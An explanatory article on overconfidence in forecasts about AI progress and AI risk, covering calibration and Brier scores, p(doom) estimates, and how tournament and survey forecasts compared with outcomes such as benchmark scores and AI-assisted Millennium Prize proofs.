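# Overconfidence in forecasts about AI and AI risk

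## What overconfidence is and how it can be detected

In forecasting, overconfidence means giving probabilities that are more extreme, or ranges that are narrower, than one's accuracy justifies. Psychologists have studied it since at least the 1970s, mostly with quiz questions and with forecasts about politics and the economy. Overconfidence about artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer subject and a harder one to study, because few forecasts about AI are based on much data. Even so, researchers, company heads and professional forecasters regularly estimate when AI systems will outperform people at all work, or how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

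The best-known forecast about AI risk is p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Published values run from almost 0% to almost 100%. Scribner (2026) collected several for the news site Axios in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99%; Elon Musk, around 20%; Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, 10% to 25%; and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks any figure is a wild guess but considers doom a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, as the L.A. Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

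Panels of experts tend to give lower probabilities, at least on narrower questions. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used its recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), to ask experts how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the people alive within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 1% chance by 2050 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 5% if it is rapid (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*).

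Whether any of these people are overconfident depends on how accurate they are, so the first step is to measure their accuracy. The people at the ends of the list aren't necessarily overconfident, because extreme probabilities are often right. For example, anyone should be more than 99.99% sure that the sun will rise tomorrow.

### Credences, outcomes and scores

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim, and it measures how strongly she believes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone with a credence of 0.8 in a claim should be willing to pay up to $80 for a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true. The claim has to be a proposition, something that is either true or false, such as "AI will cause human extinction by 2100".

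Credences should obey the rules of probability. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation would pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false, losing $5 either way. But these rules can't settle an argument about p(doom), because giving 99.99% to doom and 0.01% to survival is coherent, and so is the reverse. Choosing between those forecasts requires evidence beyond the forecaster's own credences.

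Forecasts are checked against outcomes. A forecasting question resolves when an outcome settles it under rules fixed in advance, and anyone can then score the forecast. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance will happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, because a single event either happens or doesn't, which can't show whether a 70% forecast was calibrated.

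The usual score for individual forecasts is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 90% probability to each of 100 events, 70 of which happen, scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 on each event that happens and (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 on each that doesn't, for a mean of 0.25. If she had said 70% every time, those scores would have been 0.09 and 0.49, for a mean of 0.21.

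The difference of 0.04 is the price of her overconfidence, and it is no accident that it equals (0.9 − 0.7)². If she states the same probability p every time and the events happen with frequency f, the mean Brier score works out as

(p − f)² + f(1 − f).

The left-hand term is calibration error, which she could remove by changing her number. To reduce the right-hand term, she would have to learn which of the events are more likely to happen. Suppose a colleague looks at the same 100 questions and gives 90% to 60 of them, of which 54 come true, and 40% to the other 40, of which 16 come true. He is calibrated at both levels, and his mean score is 0.15. Researchers call this ability to separate events that happen from those that don't "resolution", but "discrimination" is a clearer word because the ability is unrelated to a question resolving. Discrimination also justifies extreme probabilities.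 The colleague could reasonably say 90% on more than half the questions because he had identified a group in which 90% came true.

### Too extreme, too narrow, or too proud

Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), found that psychologists had been using "overconfidence" to mean three different things. Overestimation is overrating one's own performance in absolute terms, as when a student thinks she got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is overrating oneself relative to others, as when a student thinks she came top of the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate, and it typically shows up as estimated ranges that are too narrow.

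Forecasts about AI are mainly prone to overprecision. Someone who is 90% sure that a milestone will arrive between 2029 and 2032 has given a narrow range, which is overprecise if she doesn't know enough to justify it. On yes-or-no questions, overprecision and overestimation overlap. Moore and Healy point out that being too sure one got a particular item right is both. Overplacement matters when a forecaster dismisses everyone else's forecasts because she thinks she understands AI better than they do.

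People who argue about p(doom) often confuse probabilities that are too extreme with probabilities that are too high. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), a study of how novices learn to judge medical images, distinguishes over-extremity, where probabilities are closer to 0 or 1 than the actual frequencies, from over-prediction, where they are too high across the whole scale. Its 300 participants estimated the probability that white blood cells in pictures were cancerous. Their estimates were too extreme but had hardly any lean toward one answer or the other. They classified about 70% of the cells correctly, yet almost half of their estimates were either 10% or lower or 90% or higher. On the curves fitted to their early answers, a stated 90% corresponded to a real chance of roughly two in three.

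Suppose a type of disaster happens 2% of the time, and a forecaster consistently gives it a 20% chance. Her forecasts are ten times too high, but she isn't overconfident, because she is only 80% sure of safety when 98% would be justified. A forecaster who says 0.01% is overconfident, even though his Brier score will be better than hers. So someone who gives a high probability of disaster isn't necessarily overconfident, and the claim that such forecasts are too high needs separate evidence. Moore and Healy cite some evidence of this kind, from studies in which people overestimated small risks, such as the risk of injury in a terrorist attack or of dying in the coming year.

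### What experiments and tournaments found

In the standard laboratory test, people answer a numerical question, such as the length of the Nile, by giving a range they are 90% sure contains the answer. If they were calibrated, nine ranges in ten would contain the right number. In the studies that Moore and Healy reviewed, fewer than half did. Rewording the question changes how overconfident people are, but no rewording in the work Moore and Healy cite made the ranges too wide.

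Knowing a subject doesn't reliably reduce overconfidence. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv questioned information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, about both the technology industry and the university, so that each group was expert on one topic and novice on the other. Experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, so they contained the right answer no more often than novices' ranges did. Deep knowledge of AI may therefore not protect a forecaster from overconfidence. In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues offer the explanation that people are aware they lack knowledge but don't know how to account for that in the probabilities they give.

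The difficulty of the questions also affects whether people appear overconfident. People overestimate their scores on hard quizzes and underestimate them on easy ones, and Moore and Healy show that this can happen without any bias. For example, a quiz taker might expect to get five out of ten and afterwards have only a vague sense of how she did. Her best guess lies between five and the score that vague sense suggests. If the quiz was very hard and she got one right, she may sensibly guess three, overestimating her score by two points despite reasoning correctly from what she knew. So anyone who selects questions because their answers turned out to be surprising will find apparent overconfidence in people who reasoned well.

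Outside the laboratory, the most encouraging evidence comes from a three-year forecasting tournament run by a research agency of the US intelligence services. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a given date. On average, people gave the outcome they thought most likely a 65.4% probability, and that outcome occurred 63.3% of the time. This gap is very small, especially since the agency deliberately chose hard questions.

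The gap between confidence and accuracy grew at the highest confidence levels. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time, while those made with complete certainty, about one in thirteen of the total, came true only 84% of the time. The worst of the extreme forecasts were made early in a question's forecasting period, when the least information was available.

The researchers had also randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, and to take or skip an hour of training in probability. People who worked alone without training were overconfident by 4.3 percentage points, and team members with training by 0.7. The training taught people to ask how often similar things had happened before, to average several opinions, and to watch for both overconfidence and excess caution. Forecasters in their third year were about as well calibrated as those in their first. Calibration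 also differed little with how expert people rated themselves on a question.

These findings may only partly carry over to AI. The agency picked questions with unambiguous resolution rules, most of which resolved within a year, and avoided events that looked less than 10% or more than 90% likely. Participants also saw their scores regularly. A p(doom) estimate meets none of these conditions. The tournament shows that people can be well calibrated under favourable conditions, but that even then they tend to be overconfident when they express certainty.

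*Professional forecasters can't forecast* (Irish Times, 2024) describes a study of 16,559 forecasts from a long-running survey of professional economic forecasters. The forecasters were 53% confident on average but correct only 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time. They had training, experience and regular feedback, so feedback alone evidently doesn't eliminate overconfidence.

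### Being wrong and being overconfident

Hubinger's forecast would not be overconfident just because humanity survived the decade it covers. If he put the chance of extinction at just over 10%, he thought survival was much more likely, and survival would give him a Brier score of about 0.01.

Even a clear miss is weak evidence of overconfidence by itself, because a calibrated forecaster who says 90% should miss one time in ten. If an overconfident forecaster's 90% claims come true 70% of the time, she is only three times as likely to miss as a calibrated one. In ten such forecasts, a calibrated forecaster will still miss three or more about 7% of the time. But a calibrated forecaster would miss thirty in a hundred, as in the worked example above, less than once in a million tries, provided the questions are independent of one another.

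A calibrated forecaster who says 99.99% will miss on average once in ten thousand questions, so a single miss is strong evidence of overconfidence. But a run of successes is almost no evidence of calibration. If a forecaster says 99.99% when she should say 99%, she understates her risk of being wrong by a factor of a hundred, yet she still has about a 60% chance of getting through fifty questions without an error.

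Most scorekeeping about AI goes wrong by treating related forecasts as independent. Suppose a forecaster says 90% on each of 100 questions about whether some test of AI ability will remain unbeaten at the end of the year. All of these forecasts depend on the pace of AI progress, so if progress is faster than she expected, many will be wrong together. If the questions were independent, luck would typically move her number of misses by about three either side of the expected ten. With a correlation of 0.3 between any two questions, it would move the number by about 17, and thirty misses would not be unusual. In the extreme case where the forecasts are either all right or all wrong, she has in effect made one forecast, and a calibrated person in her position would get all 100 wrong one time in ten. Likewise, someone who expected fast progress and was right on forty related questions may have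 made only one good forecast.

This is why some people who work on AI risk dislike the word. A participant in one online discussion complained that people say "overconfident" when they mean "incorrect". This person argued that if everyone building AI became a bit less sure of everything, few of their decisions about safety would change, because their mistakes are more specific. Some may rely too much on early AI systems to solve later problems. Others may be so unsure how to think about future systems that they wait, which looks more like underconfidence. Another participant answered that critics usually mean a wider set of failings, including the tendency to think well of oneself.

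A critic who thinks Yampolskiy's 99.99% is wrong because his argument has a bad premise should name the premise. To call him overconfident, the critic has to show a pattern. The best evidence would be a set of resolved forecasts, made by the same person or group at similar levels of confidence, that came true less often than stated by a margin too large for luck, after allowing for shared causes. The failure should also appear at both ends of the scale, so that events the forecaster puts at 5% happen too often and events put at 95% happen too rarely. Otherwise the forecaster may simply be leaning toward one answer. Where no outcomes exist yet, the critic can instead show that the forecaster's method produces too much certainty on questions that people can check. The same standards apply to anyone who calls near-zero forecasts overconfident.

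### Questions that leave many answers open

A question is poorly constrained when data, precedents and tested theory leave many answers open. Whether it will rain tomorrow is well constrained, because meteorologists have records of thousands of similar days and a physical theory that works. Everyone also agrees on what counts as rain, and the answer arrives within a day. In Moore and colleagues' comparison, meteorologists had an average Brier score of 0.13 on next-day rain, while the tournament's forecasters reached 0.14 only in the last week before a question closed.

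Estimates of p(doom) lack nearly all of this support. The tournament's most basic training was to ask how often something similar has happened. That question has no obvious use here, because no species has ever built a machine more capable than itself. People can use loose comparisons, such as past technologies or extinctions, but their estimate then depends largely on which comparison they pick.

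People also define "doom" differently. Scribner notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Two people who give estimates of 5% and 30% may therefore expect the same future but use the word differently. Assumptions matter as much as definitions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert's figure for 2100 was 2% assuming slow progress and 10% assuming rapid progress, a fivefold difference that is lost when someone quotes a single figure without its assumption.

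Professional economic forecasters were overconfident when they looked more than a year ahead. The New York Fed (2024) compared their estimates of their own uncertainty with the errors they went on to make, and the two roughly matched only for forecasts up to a year ahead. The data covered 1982 to 2022, according to Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024). These forecasters had long statistical series and well-studied models to draw on. Forecasts about AI often reach to 2050 or 2100, and the newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that probabilities of AI extinction do not come from a validated model or method. Hinton, who has given such a probability himself, told the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

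A sharp credence about AI risk, either a single exact probability or one close to 0 or 1, therefore needs more justification than one about tomorrow's weather, though none of this proves that any given p(doom) is overconfident. The usual way of checking forecasts also barely works here. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the method of psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the researchers behind the tournament, as pinning a forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. If the forecast is that everyone will die, waiting can only prove the optimists right, because nobody would be left to record the other result.

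A partial way around this is to forecast smaller disasters. Harford reports on the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems estimate the chance of AI-caused harms of increasing size, from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses up to the death of a tenth of humanity. Forecasts of the smaller harms will resolve often enough to be scored. Their record would be evidence about the reliability of forecasts of the larger harms to the extent that both kinds of harm have the same causes. A good record on cyberattacks would be some evidence that forecasts of a catastrophe that begins with a cyberattack are reliable, but much weaker evidence for forecasts of one that begins with an AI system unlike any that exists today.

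## Forecasts about AI that have been checked against outcomes

Many narrow forecasts about AI have resolved, although nobody can score a forecast of extinction yet. The resolved forecasts concern test scores, company revenue, the length of the tasks AI systems can complete and, since the autumn of 2026, some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. It's harder to tell whether they were also overconfident, because so many of these forecasts depended on the same thing, the overall pace of AI progress.

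### Four surprises from one tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022, ended just before ChatGPT came out. Some of its 169 participants were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had expected AI to do much worse than it did. These are the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems reached:

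| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

How bad a figure like 7.2% is depends on which probability it is. If it is the probability that the score would fall in a narrow band, a low figure is normal. A forecaster who rightly thinks ten bands equally likely will have given only 10% to whichever one comes up. If it is the probability of a score at least that high, the result was near the top of what superforecasters thought possible. The institute doesn't specify in its summary which it calculated, but it describes the scores as significantly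 higher than forecasters anticipated, which fits the second reading better. On every line of the table, the experts' figure is also two to four times the superforecasters', a difference that narrow bands can't explain.

If the four results had been unrelated, the chance of all four would be the product of their separate probabilities. For the superforecasters, that is 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 3 in 100,000, and for the experts it is about 1 in 500. Taken at face value, the superforecasters' figure would be strong evidence of poor calibration, since a calibrated forecaster would almost never be that unlucky.

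But the results were closely related. Large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, produced the high scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and whatever made them better at one test probably helped with the others and with the Olympiad. If fast progress brings all four results or none, the chance of getting all four is at its highest possible value, 2.3%, which is the smallest of the separate probabilities.

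The right figure is somewhere between these extremes. Suppose, for illustration, that the superforecasters gave very fast AI progress a 10% chance. Suppose also that they gave the results on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad chances of 80%, 65%, 90% and 22% if progress was that fast, and much lower chances if it was slower. Numbers like these can reproduce the superforecasters' column of the table, and the chance of all four results is then about 1%, more than 300 times what it would be if the questions were unrelated.

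So the four misses mostly reflect one surprise, that AI progress was much faster than the superforecasters expected. It is fair to criticise them for giving that possibility too little weight. But if they gave it a 10% chance, as in this illustration, and the right probability given what people knew in 2022 was 30%, then the fast progress favours the higher figure by only three to one. That is enough to shift an open mind, but far from enough to show that anyone was overconfident.

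Chance is a poor explanation for the surprises in the table, because they are all about AI and all in the same direction. Some surprises are still to be expected, since a calibrated forecaster answering 38 questions should see three or four results in the top tenth of her probability distribution.

### Accurate medians and narrow ranges

Forecasters surveyed more than two years later, who predicted only one year ahead, did much better. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict what AI systems would achieve by the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers with the organisers. The respondents were self-selected, and most had found the survey through social media or a newsletter. Half of all respondents expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters gave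 more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

Respondents could also give a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer, and on each question, between 35% and 39% of those who answered did so.

| Question | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (1 = human experts' baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
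| SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench: tasks from hacking competitions | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

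(Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, so the share of ranges in that row may refer to the lower score.)

The median forecasts were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and far too low on revenue. But an accurate median doesn't mean that individual forecasters were well calibrated. If half of a group forecasts 18% to 22% and the other half forecasts 58% to 62%, the group's median is about 40%. A result of 40% would match that median but fall outside every forecaster's range.

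Something a little like this happened on FrontierMath. In December 2024, while people were still filling in the survey, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast made before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was around 10% above it. The combined median was 40%, very close to the result, yet almost a quarter of the forecasters' ranges missed it. On SWE-bench Verified, the median was seven points off, but only 13% of the ranges missed the result.

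Averaged over the seven questions, 77% of the ranges contained the result. That is close to 80%, and far better than people usually do in laboratory studies. It may be the best evidence available that people who follow AI closely can give ranges of sensible width, at least a year ahead. But it covers only one year and seven outcomes, five of which are test scores that tend to rise together. In 2025 these scores rose about as fast as the forecasters expected. If progress had suddenly stalled or doubled in speed, most of the ranges would have missed. The minority who gave ranges may also have been more careful than everyone else.

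The revenue question is the clearest case of ranges that were too narrow. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Their starting figure of $4.7 billion was somewhat outdated, but tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion, according to Epoch AI. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold. More than four in ten of the ranges were too low to include the result, even though few groups could have been more optimistic about AI.

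The respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own assessments of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave 60% to a rise from low to medium risk in cybersecurity, 65% to the same rise in model autonomy, and 30% to a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three happened. The mean Brier score of these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, but three questions are far too few to say much about calibration. The 30% forecast was far off because many forecasters focused on whether a model could invent novel threats and didn't expect models to give meaningful help to people with only basic training. Such help was enough to meet OpenAI's definition of high risk.

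### Prize problems solved ahead of schedule

Unlike the forecasters in the 2022 tournament, the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel did not have the excuse that nobody had yet seen a system like ChatGPT. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, a few weeks after AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad, the institute asked 277 of them how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of these seven famous problems since 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one.

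In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. Superforecasters and members of the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely about the later dates. For 2030, a quarter of them gave 50% or more and another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2027, three-quarters of them gave 20% or less.

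On 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems. About 10,000 AI agents had worked for 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", so that an infinitesimally small part of the fluid flows infinitely fast. The proof passed a check in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of a second problem, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI model Claude, and Lean's community certified it the next day, according to the International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*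 (2026).

In substance, something that the median expert thought 10% likely by the end of 2027 has already happened twice, the first time with more than fifteen months to spare. Yet the forecasting question hasn't resolved, and it may still resolve as "No" for 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) sets the answer to "No" unless there are credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI, or people who testify to substantial help from AI, have found a solution. If people found it with AI's help, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

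According to MathWorld, the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to have won general acceptance among mathematicians before the institute will consider it. For proofs released in the autumn of 2026, that means the autumn of 2028 at the earliest. According to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the institute's president, Martin Bridson, has said that the rules date from a "pre-AI era" and that the institute hasn't decided what to do about the Riemann proof. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, called the announcement of the proof an event of enormous historical importance, but added that the principles behind the rules still hold and that there is value in assessing a proof without haste.

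LEAP's rules require only a credible report that a solution exists, not a prize, so a plain statement from the Clay institute before the end of 2027 might be enough. The five specialists could be another obstacle. Both teams working on fluid equations with AI that September relied heavily on a strategy developed by two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so a strict panellist might think that people would have completed the Navier–Stokes proof without AI. It would be harder to think this about the Riemann hypothesis, since Alpöge says Claude's technical advances went beyond his own command of some of the mathematics.

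Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, had these rules in mind when he gave only 2% for 2027. He explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he read the prize conditions and concluded that a solution would have to appear before the end of 2025 to count in time. His forecasts for 2030 and 2040, where the two-year wait mattered less, were 40% and 80%, far above the median expert's. So his 2% was mostly a forecast about the Clay institute's procedures. If the 2027 question resolves as "No", his Brier score on it will be 0.0004 and the median expert's will be 0.01. If the Clay institute moves faster than he expected and the question resolves as "Yes", the scores will be 0.96 and 0.81, even though AI's mathematical ability would be the same in both cases.

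The panel's 10% therefore reflected more than the experts' estimates of what AI could do. Many experts with low forecasts cited the two-year wait, but many also argued that AI of the current kind couldn't solve such problems at all, because the problems demand deep conceptual breakthroughs or entirely new designs of AI system. That argument was wrong, however the question resolves. Experts with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. He was about right on the date but wrong about the company. On the other side, one expert quoted the president of the Clay institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was still very far from saying anything serious about any of the problems.

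Other forecasters were also slow. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 17 people predicted when an AI system working independently would solve a Millennium Problem and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal (*When will AI solve a Millennium Problem*, 2024). Their median date is December 2035, and they give about a 27% chance of a date before 2030. Here too, the journal requirement will delay the official answer.

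When these experts made the Millennium forecasts, they had three more years of evidence than in the 2022 tournament, including the Olympiad result, yet many still put too little probability on another large jump in mathematics. Underestimating progress once could have been bad luck, but doing so again looks more like a persistent lean toward expecting slow progress. This lean is in only one direction and among one kind of forecaster. The AI Digest respondents, who began from much faster expectations, didn't share it on test scores.

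The panel's more recent forecasts have also run low so far. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the time horizon, the AI evaluator METR's measure of the longest software tasks, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. The record at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

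These experts also gave 2030 as their median date for a horizon of eight hours. Growth from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December means one doubling about every seven months. If the horizon then took until 2030 to reach eight hours, growth would have to slow abruptly to one doubling every two and a half years or more. Some experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, and the two medians may come from different people. But anyone who holds both views should be able to explain why growth would slow at the end of 2026.

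### Where forecasters expected too much

Some forecasts about AI have been too high, so raising every forecast would not fix forecasters' errors. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecaster expected the share of Americans who named computers or technology as the country's top problem to rise from around 0.4% to 2%, but it rose to only 0.625%. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was also too high, partly because respondents thought that scores usually climb quickly to the ceiling once they pass the middle. In May 2025, an Epoch AI analyst wrote that he expected AI to score clearly above 50% on FrontierMath by the end of the year. He also thought a forecast of 75% would have been reasonable. The result was 40.7%.

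Some forecasts have overestimated how useful AI would be at work. In a randomised trial in 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on some tasks and forbidden on others. Economists had predicted that the tools would cut working time by 39%, machine-learning experts 38%, and the developers 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. Even after finishing, the developers believed that AI had saved them about a fifth of their time.

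This result is hard to extend to later tools. In early 2026, METR described a second trial in which the estimates pointed toward a speed-up instead. But by then many developers were unwilling to do certain tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the trial, so METR regarded the new figures as unreliable and thought they probably understated the speed-up. The experts who were wrong about early 2025 might have been roughly right about a later year, but they had failed to allow for the possibility that a tool can do well on tests and still slow down skilled developers who know their own code.

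This is one reason to keep forecasts of ability separate from forecasts of impact. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks that AI models are becoming more impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. The developer trial fits that pattern, but the revenue figures don't, since AI companies' revenue was about twice what even an enthusiastic crowd had expected. Forecasters evidently find impact hard to predict, and they both overestimate and underestimate it.

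The 2022 tournament also included questions on climate technology, on which participants were too optimistic. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million, sixty times the actual amount.

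The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. Across all the tournament's resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, so the AI results alone don't show that superforecasters are too conservative or that subject experts know better. The errors in the two fields fit overprecision better than a general bias for or against new technology. However, the published climate figures are medians, which don't show how wide the forecasters' ranges were.

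### From the next few years to the end of the century

The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that short-run questions would help settle arguments about long-run risks. If the people who made the most accurate forecasts for 2024 also agreed about the risk of extinction by 2100, that would be a reason to trust their view. Its researchers divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' long-run forecasts. The correlations between accuracy and views on the risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

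This result is weaker than it may seem, because the participants hardly differed in accuracy, which makes any link between accuracy and beliefs about extinction hard to detect. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while educated members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The tournament had 38 questions, many of them about unlikely events that then didn't happen, so much of the remaining difference between individuals was probably luck. Neither those who worry about extinction nor those who dismiss it can cite this track record in their support, but the tournament doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for questions about 2100.

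The AI Digest survey had a similar result. Respondents who expected machines to outperform workers at everything by 2030 forecast the test scores about as accurately as those who expected this later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was well within the range of chance. Epoch AI offers an explanation for how people can agree about next year and disagree about the next decade. Two forecasters may expect the same test scores but disagree about whether the tests measure something close to general ability, and that disagreement can never be settled by test scores alone.

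Individual participants in the 2022 tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation. Both rules benefited from the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events.

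This finding is hard to apply to long-run risks, because predicting no change can be very accurate in the short run and still provide no information about the risk of extinction. Trend extrapolation has a related weakness. It can describe how test scores rise, but there is no trend in human extinctions to extend, so a forecaster needs a separate argument to connect rising scores to catastrophe.

Forecasters can have a mediocre record on yes-or-no questions without being overconfident. Metaculus analysed all of the AI forecasts on its site after a critic called its performance on such questions "near chance". The critic was referring to a mean Brier score of 0.207, which isn't much better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Metaculus replied that its combined forecasts clearly beat naive methods, and that its forecasters did better on questions with numerical answers. But a perfectly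 calibrated forecaster would also score about 0.207 by saying 29% each time about events that happen 29% of the time. Her score would be mediocre because she didn't distinguish the events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

The next large batch of the tournament's questions resolves in 2030 and should provide better evidence about long-range forecasts. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In forecasts made eight years ahead, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does affirm it, the superforecasters will have given a very low probability to another event that happened, after their 2.3% for the Olympiad. If he doesn't, hardly anyone's record will change, because forecasts of 1% and 9% both score well when the event doesn't happen.

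AI systems have become good forecasters, and they can answer far more questions than people can. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares them with superforecasters. Stadie, Kang and colleagues (2025), at the investment firm Bridgewater, built one of the first systems to match the superforecasters on it. Their system searches the news, reconciles several separate forecasts of the same event and then statistically adjusts the resulting probability to correct for language models' forecasting biases. By the summer of 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters overall, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

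Some of the benchmark's questions come from regular data series, such as share prices, where a system can work out from past values how often they rise or fall. Others come from prediction platforms and often concern novel, one-off events. Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions too, the first time any AI system had done so. This is some evidence that AI forecasters will stay accurate when they have little past data to use.

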